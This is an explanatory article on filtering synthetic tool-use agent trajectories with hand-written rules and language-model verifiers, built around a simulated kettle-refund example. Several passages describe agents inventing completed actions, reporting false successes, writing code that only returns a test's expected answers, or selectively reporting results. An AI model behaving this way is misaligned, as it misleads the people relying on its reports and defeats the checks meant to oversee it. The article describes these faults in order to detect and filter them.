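# Rule-based checkers and language-model verifiers for filtering synthetic agent training data

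## Synthetic agent trajectories and why they are checked

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can search a database, run a program, send a message or move money, and it reads the result before choosing the next step. Developers train models to do this largely on example trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, with the function's name and a value for each argument.

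*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) reports that people produce only 10 to 40 such records an hour, most of which then fail quality review. The team works at the payments company PayPal, where real customer logs are no substitute because they contain credentials and personal data. Developers therefore have models write the records instead. These synthetic trajectories contain many mistakes, so before training, developers filter them with hand-written rules, other language models as verifiers, or both.

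### How a synthetic trajectory comes about

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one model invents a plausible user goal, a set of tools and a correct answer. A second model attempts the task, calling tools and reading the results. Only attempts that pass some check go into the training set. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, built a public collection of 1.5 million trajectories in a similar way, using nearly 500 real tool servers. Five models wrote the tasks and three attempted them. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B did both, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three that attempted tasks, later graded the attempts.

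When the task is a conversation, another model plays the user. In *WRIT* (2026), the simulated user works from a request and instructions on how to behave, the agent works from a company policy and a list of tools, and an ordinary program executes the agent's calls. Other developers also simulate the tools, using a language model to make up a response to each call. This takes few resources, but a simulated tool can return an account or a transaction that exists nowhere in the scenario, and every later turn then builds on it. To counter this, Khedar and colleagues add a model that keeps a running record of the simulated world, and each tool response has to agree with that record. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, using a single model to write the whole trajectory in one pass from a text that describes a procedure. The model writes the user's lines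 and the tools' responses too, without running any tools.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that even a high-quality solver produces a long tail of poor runs. In some, the agent does the task the wrong way or inefficiently. In others, it fails to consult the user when it should.

### What training does with a bad record

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the output its developers want. For an agent, each turn becomes an example, as in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), and the model learns to produce that turn's reasoning and action given everything before it. Training raises the probability of each recorded token (a word or piece of one), but only in text the agent wrote, meaning its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. The user's messages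 and the tools' responses serve only as context. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that tool responses are excluded from training because a model trained to reproduce them learns to hallucinate them.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer generates many attempts, keeps those that a checker accepts, and trains a model to imitate them. In mathematics the checker typically compares final answers, which is how *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines the method. In programming it runs tests. *Marathoner* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks under each of three agent programs, and kept only the runs whose results passed every unit test (a small program that checks one piece of behaviour). The training set contained 40,820 runs.

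Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write out the quantity that training minimises. Slightly simplified, and with the filter made explicit, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau} c(\tau) \sum_{k} m_k \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $x_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for the rest. The checker's verdict $c(\tau)$ is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. No term depends on whether $x_k$ is true or sensible, so in an accepted trajectory an invented order number counts as much as a real one.

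Failed runs in the training data do measurable damage, though less than the formula might suggest. Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on agents' attempts to fix software bugs. After training on 5,000 successful runs, the model solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports. With 5,000 failed runs added, it solved 28.5%. But the model had solved 7.0% before fine-tuning, and training on the failed runs alone raised that to about 28%, because most steps in a failed run are good.

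Successful runs also contain bad steps. A critic model marked 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs as harmful, but it found only 28% of the steps that the researchers had labelled harmful, so the figure is a poor estimate of the true share. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary fine-tuning treats every token of an expert's run alike, even though expert runs include failed tool calls and other missteps that the expert later recovered from.

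### One refund, done properly and done badly

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests verifiers on a simulated customer-support desk. Suppose a customer wants a $60 refund for a kettle. A clean run of the desk's refund procedure takes six steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | Looks up the order | One kettle, product number KT-310, $60 |
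| 3 | Fetches the refund policy for KT-310 | Full refund within 30 days |
| 4 | Checks the order's eligibility | Eligible for $60 |
| 5 | Issues a refund of $60 | Refund complete |
| 6 | Tells the customer that $60 is on its way | |

Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 5 and passes the amount as the words "sixty dollars" where the tool expects a number. The tool returns an error, the agent tries again with 60, and the customer gets the money. A program that compares each call with the tool's definition catches this **malformed call**, but one that checks only the final balance misses it because the second attempt succeeded. *xLAM* (Zhang, Lan et al., 2024) reports similar calls in public agent data, such as a list wrapped in quotation marks so that it became plain text, and says that converting the type could repair most of them. Discarding the whole run may be excessive. Meta's report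 on a small agent model, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes keeping such runs but not training on the bad call, which amounts to setting $m_k$ to 0 for the call's tokens.

An **invented product number** is harder to catch. At step 3 the agent asks for the policy on KT-130, which appears in neither the request nor any response. The call is well formed, so it passes a format check. A real catalogue would return an error that a program can detect, but a simulated one might return a convincing policy for a kettle that does not exist. A rule that searches the earlier text for the value works with either catalogue, and Mohammadi's rule caught every instance. An exact string search works for product numbers, but it would wrongly flag a date the agent had worked out from "next Friday". Zhang and colleagues used a language model to find ungrounded values for roughly this reason.

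In the third bad version, the agent goes straight from the policy to the refund and **skips the eligibility check**. The refund tool pays anyway, as a real payments system might. This customer happened to be eligible, so $60 is the right amount and the reply matches the clean run's word for word. Comparing account balances therefore reveals nothing wrong. A language model that receives only the request and the reply can't detect the fault either, because its input is the same as for the clean run. Detecting it requires a rule that forbids refunds before an eligibility check, or a model that reads the steps. An agent trained on this run learns to pay without checking, and the next customer may not be eligible. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a similar failure with higher stakes, in which a medical benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a deliberately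 skipped laboratory check.

In the last example, the agent completes all six steps correctly, but its reply adds an **invented promise**: "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The balance and every tool call are correct, but no tool cancelled anything. Mohammadi's eight rules did not cover the wording of replies, so they missed this fault every time. A language model with the full record could compare the sentence with the tools' responses, but the model that came closest to reliable on the other faults usually missed this one.

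### What a check covers and what carries it out

An outcome check examines only the final answer or the end state, while a process check examines the individual reasoning steps and tool calls. A rule-based checker or a model-based verifier can do either. A rule-based checker is a program that accepts or rejects a trajectory by conditions specified in advance. A model-based verifier, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the trajectory or evidence from it and judges whether it is good. For example, the ban on refunds before an eligibility check is a rule-based process check, and a language model that grades only the reply performs a model-based outcome check.

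Rule-based checks include running an agent's code against unit tests and comparing databases. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), a program replays the agent's calls and a reference solution from the same starting state and keeps the run if both end in the same state. This comparison doesn't work for tasks that only look something up, because neither replay changes anything, so a second rule requires the agent's calls to include the reference calls. Together, the two rules cut 12,490 runs to 6,718.

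A fixed rule can also come from a language model. For TOUCAN, Xu and colleagues use a program to check whether an attempt used the required tools in the required order, but the model that wrote the task also supplies the list of required tools. The program applies that list consistently, so if the model left out the eligibility check that refunds need, the program will never flag an attempt for skipping it.

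Model-based verifiers often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that the model scores one by one. For the refund, the criteria might include whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity, whether it checked eligibility before paying, and whether every statement in the reply is supported by a tool response. The verifier that *Fara-1.5* uses for tasks on live websites writes a new rubric for each task and passes runs that score at least 0.8. An agentic verifier can also open files, run scripts or call tools before it decides. To check the promise about the subscription, it could query the subscription records.

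### Counting a checker's mistakes

A false acceptance is a bad trajectory that the checker lets into the training set, and a false rejection is a good one that it throws away. Suppose a developer has 1,000 attempts at refund tasks, of which 700 are clean and 300 are faulty, with 75 showing each of the four faults above. The developer wants to reject all 300. The checker's two rules require that calls match the tools' definitions and that every product or order number appear earlier in the text. It catches the 75 malformed calls and the 75 invented numbers, but passes the 75 skipped checks and the 75 invented promises, which makes 150 false acceptances. It also makes 20 false rejections, all of them clean runs in which the customer typed the order number with a hyphen and the agent left the hyphen out.

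The training set then holds 830 trajectories, 680 of them good. Precision, the share of accepted trajectories that are good, is 680/830, or 82%. Recall, the share of good trajectories that the checker accepts, is 680/700, or 97%.

Many studies measure how well a checker flags faulty runs, which changes the meaning of precision and recall. The checker flagged 170 runs, 150 of them correctly, so its precision is 88%. It caught 150 of the 300 faulty runs, so its recall is 50%. A developer could correctly advertise the same two rules as having a recall of 97%, based on good runs kept, or 50%, based on faulty runs caught. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is one study that defines recall as the share of errors caught.

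### From school mathematics to layered filters

Learned verifiers for multi-step reasoning became prominent with work on arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI collected 8,500 grade-school math problems, had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the top one became the answer, which helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. The verifier was used to choose answers, not to filter training data. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct.

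The tool-use datasets of 2023 were checked much less thoroughly. In *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote both the instructions and the solutions for 16,464 real APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another). The researchers dropped instructions that relied on APIs outside the supplied set and kept only solution paths that counted as passed, which left 126,486 examples. They also executed the API calls, unlike those in some earlier datasets, as they pointed out. Iskander and colleagues later examined this dataset and ToolAlpaca, another from 2023. They observed that nobody had explicitly assessed the quality of either, and they found errors in a large share of both.

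Filters that combine rules with a language model appeared in 2024. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024), from Salesforce, checked each generated example's format, then executed its calls, then had a language model judge whether the results met the request. The first two checks take less compute, and they caught most of the bad examples from weaker models. Of 40,000 examples from DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 4,311 failed on format, 15,496 on execution and 6,424 on meaning, leaving about a third. For the much larger DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 84% of examples passed, but the language model still rejected 2,165 that had run without error. ToolACE, another 2024 dataset, also used both rules and a model.

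In October 2026, Meta used the same basic design with more layers. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the team kept runs from a larger teacher model only if they scored above a reward threshold, and rejected any with invalid tool-call structures. For synthetic tasks, where a model wrote both the scenario and the rubric, fixed filters removed duplicates and runs that missed their goal. A judging stage then removed runs with hallucinations, unvalidated outcomes or false successes, where the agent reported doing something it had not done.

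## How rule-based checkers work

The simplest conditions in a rule-based checker need only the text of the trajectory. Others also need the tools' definitions, working tools, a list of required steps or a reference solution, all of which someone has to prepare. It makes sense to check the conditions that take the least work first, so that fewer trajectories remain for the others.

### Format

An agent usually writes a tool call in JSON, a text format for structured data. The most basic rule is that a program must be able to read the call.

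```
for each call in the trajectory:
    reject unless the call parses as JSON
    reject unless it has a function name and arguments
```

In APIGen, Liu and colleagues used a program to extract the user's query and the function calls that answer it from each example, and discarded any example where this failed. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, where one model writes the whole conversation, Xu and colleagues also checked that the tags marking each speaker's text were closed properly.

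Some equally simple rules apply to the whole run. For TOUCAN, Xu and colleagues drop runs in which the agent never started or could not reach the tool server, runs with no tool calls, and runs that contain file paths from a local machine. *OpenVisTool* (2026), which produces trajectories for agents that work on images, also rejects runs with more than 30 rounds of tool use, missing outputs or references to invalid files. Such rules have to fit the task. TOUCAN includes requests that none of the supplied tools can serve, so that agents learn to decline them. For these requests, the team reverses the rule on tool calls and keeps only runs without any.

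All four faulty refunds from the earlier example pass a format check. Even the refund of "sixty dollars" is valid JSON, because JSON doesn't restrict how a refund amount is written.

### Tool definitions

A tool's definition lists its arguments, their types and which ones are required. A program can check every call against this definition.

```
definition = tools[call.name]        # reject if there is none
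reject if a required argument is missing
reject if an argument is not in the definition
reject if a value has the wrong type
```

This check catches "sixty dollars" but not the invented product KT-130, which is a string just like the real KT-310. Both APIGen and *Unlocking Implicit Experience* check function names and arguments this way. APIGen's format stage, which includes the check, removed 2% to 11% of the examples, depending on the model that generated them.

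A checker can also repair a tool call. *ParaTool* (2026), a project that builds knowledge of tools into a model's weights, uses mapping rules to correct small mismatches such as wrong capitalisation. This is safe when only one correction is possible. Turning "sixty dollars" into 60 takes more interpretation, and rules for such conversions can introduce new errors.

The share of data that a rule removes depends heavily on where the data came from. *API Pack* (2024), a large collection of API calls in several programming languages, lost about 1% of its examples (11,459 of 1,153,565) when its developers removed invalid calls. IBM's API Hub supplied 9,923 of the removed examples and lost 36% of its total, while another source, Swaggerhub, lost none.

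### Where the values came from

To catch KT-130, a program has to look at what the agent knew when it made the call.

```
for each identifier in call.arguments:
    reject unless it occurs in the request
        or in a tool response before this call
```

The checker searches only earlier text because a simulated catalogue that receives a query about KT-130 will probably repeat the number in its response. A search of the whole record would find the number there and pass the run.

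The rule covers only identifiers, because an exact search wrongly flags derived values such as a date worked out from "next Friday". *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu et al.) instead uses the model Qwen3-32B to judge whether the conversation supplies each value or lets the agent reasonably derive it.

A value can also have a source and still be wrong. If the customer mistypes the order number and the agent copies it, the rule finds the number in the request and passes the call. *RODS* (2026), a system that generates multi-turn tasks for tool-using agents, uses a language model to check that values match the state of the environment, even when the user has said something else.

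### Running the calls

The next kind of rule needs working tools.

```
result = execute(call)
reject if result is an error or a timeout
```

Liu and colleagues ran Python functions in a separate process and sent the other calls to live web services, which report whether a request succeeded. This execution stage removed more examples than their other rule stage. It rejected 9% to 43% of the well-formed examples, again depending on the model that wrote them.

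Requiring working tools limits what the training data can cover. Liu and colleagues started with ToolLLM's 16,464 web APIs and kept 3,539, after dropping those that failed a test call, had faulty documentation or took no parameters. For TOUCAN, Xu and colleagues found about 2,800 tool servers. Only 871 could be accessed remotely without credentials, and 495 remained after they used test questions to remove servers with faulty tools. They acknowledge that this filtering may leave out widely used services such as GitHub and Notion.

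In the refund example, this rule catches "sixty dollars" and, with a real catalogue, KT-130. Whether to discard a run in which the agent then recovers is a policy decision. TOUCAN excludes runs with failures in the tool responses, so it would discard the "sixty dollars" run. *HyperTool* (2026), whose agents issue tool calls in blocks, rejects runs with *unresolved* execution failures, so it could keep a run in which the agent recovers.

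A call can run without error and still be the wrong call. In APIGen's third stage, a language model judged the examples that had run successfully and rejected between 6% and 34% of them, depending on which model had written them. In a typical rejected example, the user asked for several things and the calls delivered only one. Among the examples written by Mixtral-8x22B, the judge removed slightly more (6,863) than the two rule stages together (6,753). Some of these rejections were probably mistakes, so the figures are only a rough guide to what the rules missed. They also come from single requests with no conversation, and longer runs give an agent more chances to make a valid but wrong call.

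### Required tools in the required order

None of the rules so far would catch the agent that skipped the eligibility check, because every call it made was correct. To catch the skipped step, the checker needs a description of the procedure.

```
required = [find_customer, find_order, get_policy,
            check_eligibility, issue_refund]
reject unless the trajectory contains these calls in this order
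```

The rule allows other calls in between. The run without the eligibility check fails, but the run with the invented promise passes because the rule checks only function names. The run with KT-130 also passes if the simulated catalogue accepts that value.

A developer who cares only about the payment can write a narrower rule:

```
reject if issue_refund comes before check_eligibility
```

A checker that tests only the final result lets the agent look up the customer and the order in either sequence, so it rejects fewer good runs than a checker that requires fixed steps. It also misses more bad runs. For example, an agent that never confirmed the customer's identity would pass if the final result was correct.

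Such a rule can label a trajectory without rejecting it. In TOUCAN, each trajectory has labels for the share of required tools that the run used and for whether it used them in the correct order. The paper's example record is labeled as having used one of the three required tools and failed the order check. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on TOUCAN, they selected runs that had used every required tool and had high scores from language-model judges, but they don't list correct order among their criteria. With some rebalancing between categories, this left 119,300 of the 1.5 million trajectories. Trajectories in the full collection have not necessarily passed these checks, so anyone who trains on it has to choose a threshold.

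### Comparing end states

Instead of prescribing the steps, a checker can look at what they achieved.

```
reset the database, run the reference calls, save the result as A
reset the database, run the agent's calls, save the result as B
reject unless A and B match
```

For the refund, both databases should show a payment of $60 and an order marked as refunded. The comparison has to ignore fields such as the time of payment, which differ between two correct runs. The comparison catches a wrong amount or a refund on the wrong order, even when the calls are well formed, but it misses the skipped eligibility check and the invented promise.

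*AgentSkiller* (2026) generates tasks and data for agents across many domains. It runs its trajectories on tool servers and discards any that don't reach the intended end state. A language model writes a script that logs in, makes the calls in sequence and checks the returned values. Once a script has worked for one type of task, the system stores it so that a model doesn't have to write it again.

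When the task is a question, a rule-based checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. *OpenVisTool* does this for questions about charts. When the agent has to click on a described item on a screen, *OpenVisTool* checks whether the click landed inside the item's bounding box.

### Unit tests

Comparing an agent's output with a reference works poorly when the agent has to produce a program or a document, because many different files can be correct. Unit tests check the output's behaviour instead. For example, if the company asks an agent to write the function that calculates refunds under its 30-day policy, the tests can run the function and check the refunds it returns.

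```
assert refund_due(price=60, days=10) == 60
assert refund_due(price=60, days=45) == 0
```

A unit-test checker accepts any program that passes its tests, regardless of the program's internal design or the steps the agent took to write it. This flexibility is the main appeal of unit tests and the reason training sets for programming agents such as Marathoner rely on them.

A function that stops paying refunds after 20 days would pass the two tests above. A third test at day 30 would catch that mistake, but only if somebody thought to write it. The tests also don't show whether the agent worked sensibly. It might have deleted another file along the way, or read the tests and written a function that just returns the two expected answers.

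### Good runs that rules reject

A rule often describes one way of doing a task, and an agent may find another. Suppose the refund desk also has a tool that returns the customer and the order together. An agent that uses it saves a step and serves the customer just as well, but the run fails the ordered-list check above because `find_customer` and `find_order` are missing. End-state comparison allows more variation in the steps, but it still rejects valid outcomes that differ from the reference solution's. If the policy allows either a card refund or store credit and the reference solution uses the card, every run that gives store credit fails, even when the customer asked for it.

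Some developers deliberately discard correct runs. To teach multi-step work, *WebWatcher* (2025), a project on agents that research questions using text and images, removes every run with fewer than three tool calls. This filter rejects even a run that finds the right answer in two searches. Whether that is a false rejection depends on what the developer wants to teach, but the filtered data contains no examples of these more efficient solutions.

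The usual remedy is to list more acceptable routes, which takes someone's time, or to relax the conditions, which lets through more bad runs.

### Bad runs that rules accept

An agent can satisfy an outcome rule by luck. The agent that skipped the eligibility check passed because the customer happened to be eligible. An agent can also guess the right answer to a research question, so *WebWatcher*'s filter first matches the final answer, then has GPT-4o review each step and discard runs with invented content, contradictions or unjustified tool calls.

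An agent can also make a harmful mistake and then undo it. If it refunds $600 instead of $60, notices the error, reverses the payment and refunds $60, the final balance is correct. A checker that compares only balances accepts the run, and fine-tuning then teaches the mistaken payment along with the correction. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), which describes a large dataset for tool use, reports that coherent runs can still contain failed attempts and calls based on wrong assumptions. The ToolMind pipeline therefore uses a language model to judge each turn separately and excludes the bad turns from training. Its whole-run filter was also a language model, but the same problem arises with any checker that gives a long run a single verdict.

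Process rules can fail in a similar way when the tools' responses are invented. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu and colleagues print a complete example in which a customer orders a picture frame with non-glare glass. The agent explains that this glass comes in sizes up to 60 by 70 cm, so the customer's frame of 56 by 76 cm is too large. It suggests a narrower border, which reduces the frame to 54 by 74 cm. The simulated tool reports that this fits, although 74 cm is still over the 70 cm limit, and the agent places the order. The calls pass structural rules because they are well formed and their values come from the conversation. A one-line comparison with the size limit would have caught the contradiction, but a developer would need a rule like that for every product and every limit in the dataset.

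### Mistakes in the task itself

Rules that use a reference solution can misjudge agents when the reference is wrong. Suppose the model that wrote the refund task misread the price and recorded $50 as the correct refund. The end-state rule then rejects every agent that refunds the right amount and accepts one that makes the same mistake.

Developers can check the reference before they use it. *RODS* reruns the reference calls from a fresh starting state and confirms that every function in them exists. These tests show that the reference runs, but not that it answers the request, since a refund for the wrong amount would also run without errors. A language model then judges whether the reference does exactly what the user asked.

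*FinToolSyn* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies rules and a language model to the definitions of 43,066 synthetic financial tools. It sends each faulty definition back for revision with a report on what is wrong. The whole pipeline discarded less than 10% of items, and annotators with financial training accepted 94.2% of a sample of the finished data. The acceptance rate is better evidence of quality, because the pipeline repairs so much that the low discard rate is a poor measure of how many items were faulty to begin with.

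The task may also be impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with tasks for an agent to complete on them. An agent completed a task if the site's database met a specified condition. The researchers searched for a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that would meet each task's condition, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks. A filter that required the condition to be met would probably reject every run on the remaining tasks, however capable the agent.

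Structural rules helped very little. They checked whether every page was reachable from the home page, whether links led to existing pages, whether database values had valid types and ranges, and whether the fields shown on a page existed in the database. The share of feasible tasks rose to 53.2%, and the number of defects that blocked a task fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per site. Such rules miss defects like a checkout page without a submit button, where the links work and the prices are valid numbers but nobody can place an order.

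| Method | Feasible tasks | Blocking defects per site | Tasks people completed | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 48.6% | 4.9 | 36.9% | – |
| Structural rules | 53.2% | 4.1 | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 verifier | 70.4% | 2.7 | 54.3% | 12 |
| Full method | 94.8% | 0.7 | 91.4% | 18 |

The full method combines the structural rules with four specialised verifiers and repairs the defects they find. Its feasibility score of 94.8% is somewhat inflated, because the method keeps repairing a site until its own search finds a way to complete each task, and the researchers measured feasibility in a similar way. The success rate of human testers is a more independent measure, and it rose almost as high. With the structural rules alone, that rate fell, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

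These websites were built for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts, but a fine-tuning filter using the same success conditions would have the same problem. Mechanical checks can still help. One of the four verifiers looks for a working sequence of actions, and without it the share of feasible tasks dropped from 94.8% to 75.6%. The structural rules did badly because they checked the parts of each site separately and didn't test whether the task could be completed.

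## How model-based verifiers work

Hand-written rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated. A model-based verifier works from instructions in ordinary language, so one instruction, such as "reject replies that claim something the agent never did", can cover many faults. The builder has to decide what to show the model, what to ask in the prompt, and how a program turns the answer into a decision to keep or drop the trajectory.

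### What the verifier receives

The smallest useful input is the customer's request and the agent's final reply, which are enough to tell whether the reply deals with the request. Adding the end state, including a list of the customer's subscriptions, would let the verifier catch the invented promise, because the subscription would still be active. The verifier needs the transcript to find the skipped eligibility check.

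When an agent works through a screen, its last few screenshots usually show whether a form was submitted, but not whether the agent ticked the wrong box three pages earlier. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a general method for scoring attempts with a language model. To score robots' attempts for reinforcement learning, they give the model video frames taken at regular intervals throughout each attempt.

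A verifier also needs the standard the agent should have met. Without the company's refund procedure, a model can't determine that the eligibility check was required, so it would probably accept a run that skipped it.

### What the prompt asks

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether the trajectory is good. Kwok and colleagues argue that this question combines several, and that a model often answers only the most prominent one. They gave a model pairs of attempts at the same command-line task, one successful and one failed, and measured accuracy as how often the successful attempt scored higher. They tried three narrower questions, about the task's requirements, the output's format and signs of errors in the logs. Individually, the questions gave accuracies of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. The gain is small, but separate answers also let the developer see what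 kind of fault the verifier found. ToolACE also splits the judgement into separate questions.

A compact prompt for the refund desk might look like this:

```
Check this customer-support run before we train on it. You have the
refund procedure and the full record, including tool responses.

Answer YES, NO or UNCLEAR, and cite the steps you relied on.
1. Did the agent identify the customer and the order before acting?
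2. Does every product number, order number and amount in a tool call
   come from the request or an earlier tool response?
3. Did a successful eligibility check come before the refund?
4. Was the refund the amount that the check allowed?
5. List each action that the reply says the agent took. Does a
   successful tool response confirm every one?

The agent's own statements are not evidence. Ignore tone and length.
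End with ACCEPT if all five answers are YES. Otherwise end with REJECT.
```

| Fault | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| Refund of "sixty dollars" | Nothing in this prompt; a rule compares the call with the tool's definition |
| Invented product KT-130 | Question 2, because the number appears nowhere before the call |
| Skipped eligibility check | Question 3 |
| Invented promise about the subscription | Question 5 |

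A program would be more dependable than a model at telling KT-130 from the similar but real KT-310. But a model should recognise an order number with or without its hyphen, which the exact search in the earlier example did not. Question 5 makes the model list the reply's claims before judging them, because Mohammadi's best verifier usually missed the invented promise. A developer would have to test whether the list helps. Treating UNCLEAR as a rejection reduces false acceptances but discards more good runs.

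The judge in *HyperTool* has a longer prompt of this kind. The judge traces backwards from the final answer to the tool calls that support it, then checks the code and the agent's reading of each result. It also checks for selective reporting. For example, an agent asked whether a share price rose between two dates should compare closing prices. If the agent tries several definitions of a rise and reports only the one that fits, the trajectory scores 0, even if the arithmetic is right. A trajectory scores 1 only if it passes every test.

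The same prompt tells the judge to ignore attempts that the agent abandoned or corrected. Runs that recover from a mistake can therefore pass, but their abandoned steps stay in the training data.

### How an answer becomes a decision

A yes-or-no answer can be used directly, but numerical scores require the developer to choose a threshold, and averaging them can hide a serious fault. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) filters synthetic trajectories using six scores from 1 to 10. Three cover the request (its fit with the tools, clarity and naturalness) and three cover the agent's work (success, grounding in the tool responses, and efficiency). A single-turn trajectory passes if its lowest score is at least 4 and its average is at least 8. A trajectory that scores 4 for grounding and 9 for everything else averages 8.2, so it passes despite doubtful support for its answer. A higher minimum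 for grounding would prevent this.

A printed score also hides how sure the model was. A model that prints 5 may have been almost as likely to print 4. Kwok and colleagues therefore read the probability that the model assigns to every possible score and calculate the average:

$$s = \sum_{v} v\,p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the score $v$. They calculate $s$ several times for each criterion and average the results.

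Suppose a verifier scores two refund runs from 1 to 5. For the clean run, it assigns 90% probability to a 5 and 10% to a 4, for an expected score of 4.9. For the run with the invented promise, it assigns 55% to a 5, 25% to a 4 and 20% to a 2, for an expected score of 4.15. The most likely score is 5 for both, so a filter that uses only that score can't tell them apart, but a threshold of 4.5 on the expected score can.

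Kwok and colleagues describe a real case in which two agents had to speed up a slow database query. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other tested its version only on a database it had created. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the difference but called the successful run only "slightly cleaner". The scores over 100 evaluations were as follows:

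| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 1–20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected score breaks the ties, but it ranks the worse attempt higher about a quarter of the time. Over many pairs of attempts, the simple method produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, and switching to a 20-point expected score raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

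Kwok and colleagues use their scores to pick the best of several attempts, and as rewards in reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, picking from five attempts raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have given 92.1%. This is only indirect evidence about training filters, because a filter usually judges each attempt alone. One threshold then has to work for both easy and hard tasks, and better ranking of two attempts at the same task doesn't guarantee that.

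### Rules first, then a judge

*RODS* filters synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning, not agents' attempts at them. Each task consists of a user's messages and the reference calls that fulfil the user's requests. The filter combines rules with a model-based verifier and allows one repair.

A program first applies the rule-based checks. It reruns the reference calls, checks their functions, and rejects calls containing lists of more than five items or strings of more than 200 characters. An agent would be unlikely to reproduce longer values exactly, so it would probably fail the task.

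Qwen3-32B then judges the remaining tasks on five criteria:

- The user's messages ask for exactly what the calls do.
- The values in the calls match the simulated environment.
- The conversation progresses logically from turn to turn.
- The messages sound like a real user.
- Any deliberate gap, such as a missing detail that the agent should ask about, is really there.

The judge writes its reasons and then accepts or rejects the task. After a rejection, the model decides whether the problem is in the calls or the wording. If the calls are wrong, the pipeline drops the task. If the wording is wrong, the model rewrites the message once and the judge checks it again. The pipeline drops the task if the judge rejects it a second time.

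Suppose a user asks for a full refund on a $60 kettle, but the reference call refunds only $50. If the model marks the call as wrong, the task is discarded, but if it marks the wording as wrong, it may change the request to "please refund $50", which matches the call. The judge would then have to catch the error by comparing the amount with the order in the simulated database. Such a repair would be even worse in a filter for agents' attempts, because rewriting the customer's request to fit what the agent did would make the agent's mistake look like a correct example.

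The judge normally accepts about 63% of the tasks that reach it. That share fell to about 12% when the developers removed an earlier step that rewrites all of a conversation's messages together to make them coherent. An agent trained on data generated without this step scored 50.9% on a test of multi-turn tool use, compared with 56.0% for the full pipeline. Much of the data's quality therefore comes from better generation, and the judge filters out the remaining bad tasks.

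One of the printed examples suggests the kind of error the judge can miss. The user asks for the distance between two towns and whether the car can make the trip "with 630 miles of fuel". The reference call passes 630 as the distance to drive, although the user appears to mean the car's range. The call runs without error and the request sounds natural, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing what the number means in the request and in the call.

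### Training a verifier and giving it tools

A developer can also train a model specifically to verify. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to check solutions to mathematics problems. They collected correct and incorrect solutions and had a language model write out a check of each, using Python where needed. They kept the checks that reached the right verdict and fine-tuned the small model on about 15,000 of them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both stages assess checks only by their outcome, so a check that reaches the right verdict by bad reasoning also counts as a success.

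The finished verifier checks each solution in two directions. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts from the answer and works out what must be true for the answer to be correct, which helps find missing conditions. In each pass, the verifier plans a series of small checks, then carries them out and gives a verdict.

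In one test, verifiers picked the best of 128 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark. The original Qwen3-4B picked a correct solution for 72.4% of the problems. The trained two-way verifier reached 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it, so most of the improvement came from the training and the structured procedure. A full check took 323 seconds on average, compared with 119 for the original model. In at least half of the cases it judged wrongly, the verifier had not run any code.

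The approach also improved accuracy outside mathematics. The trained verifier correctly judged 70.9% of programming solutions, up from 57.1% for the original model, and 66.0% of answers to questions that required searching several documents, up from 40.0%. The question-answering test covered only 150 questions, and neither test involved long records of an agent acting on a system.

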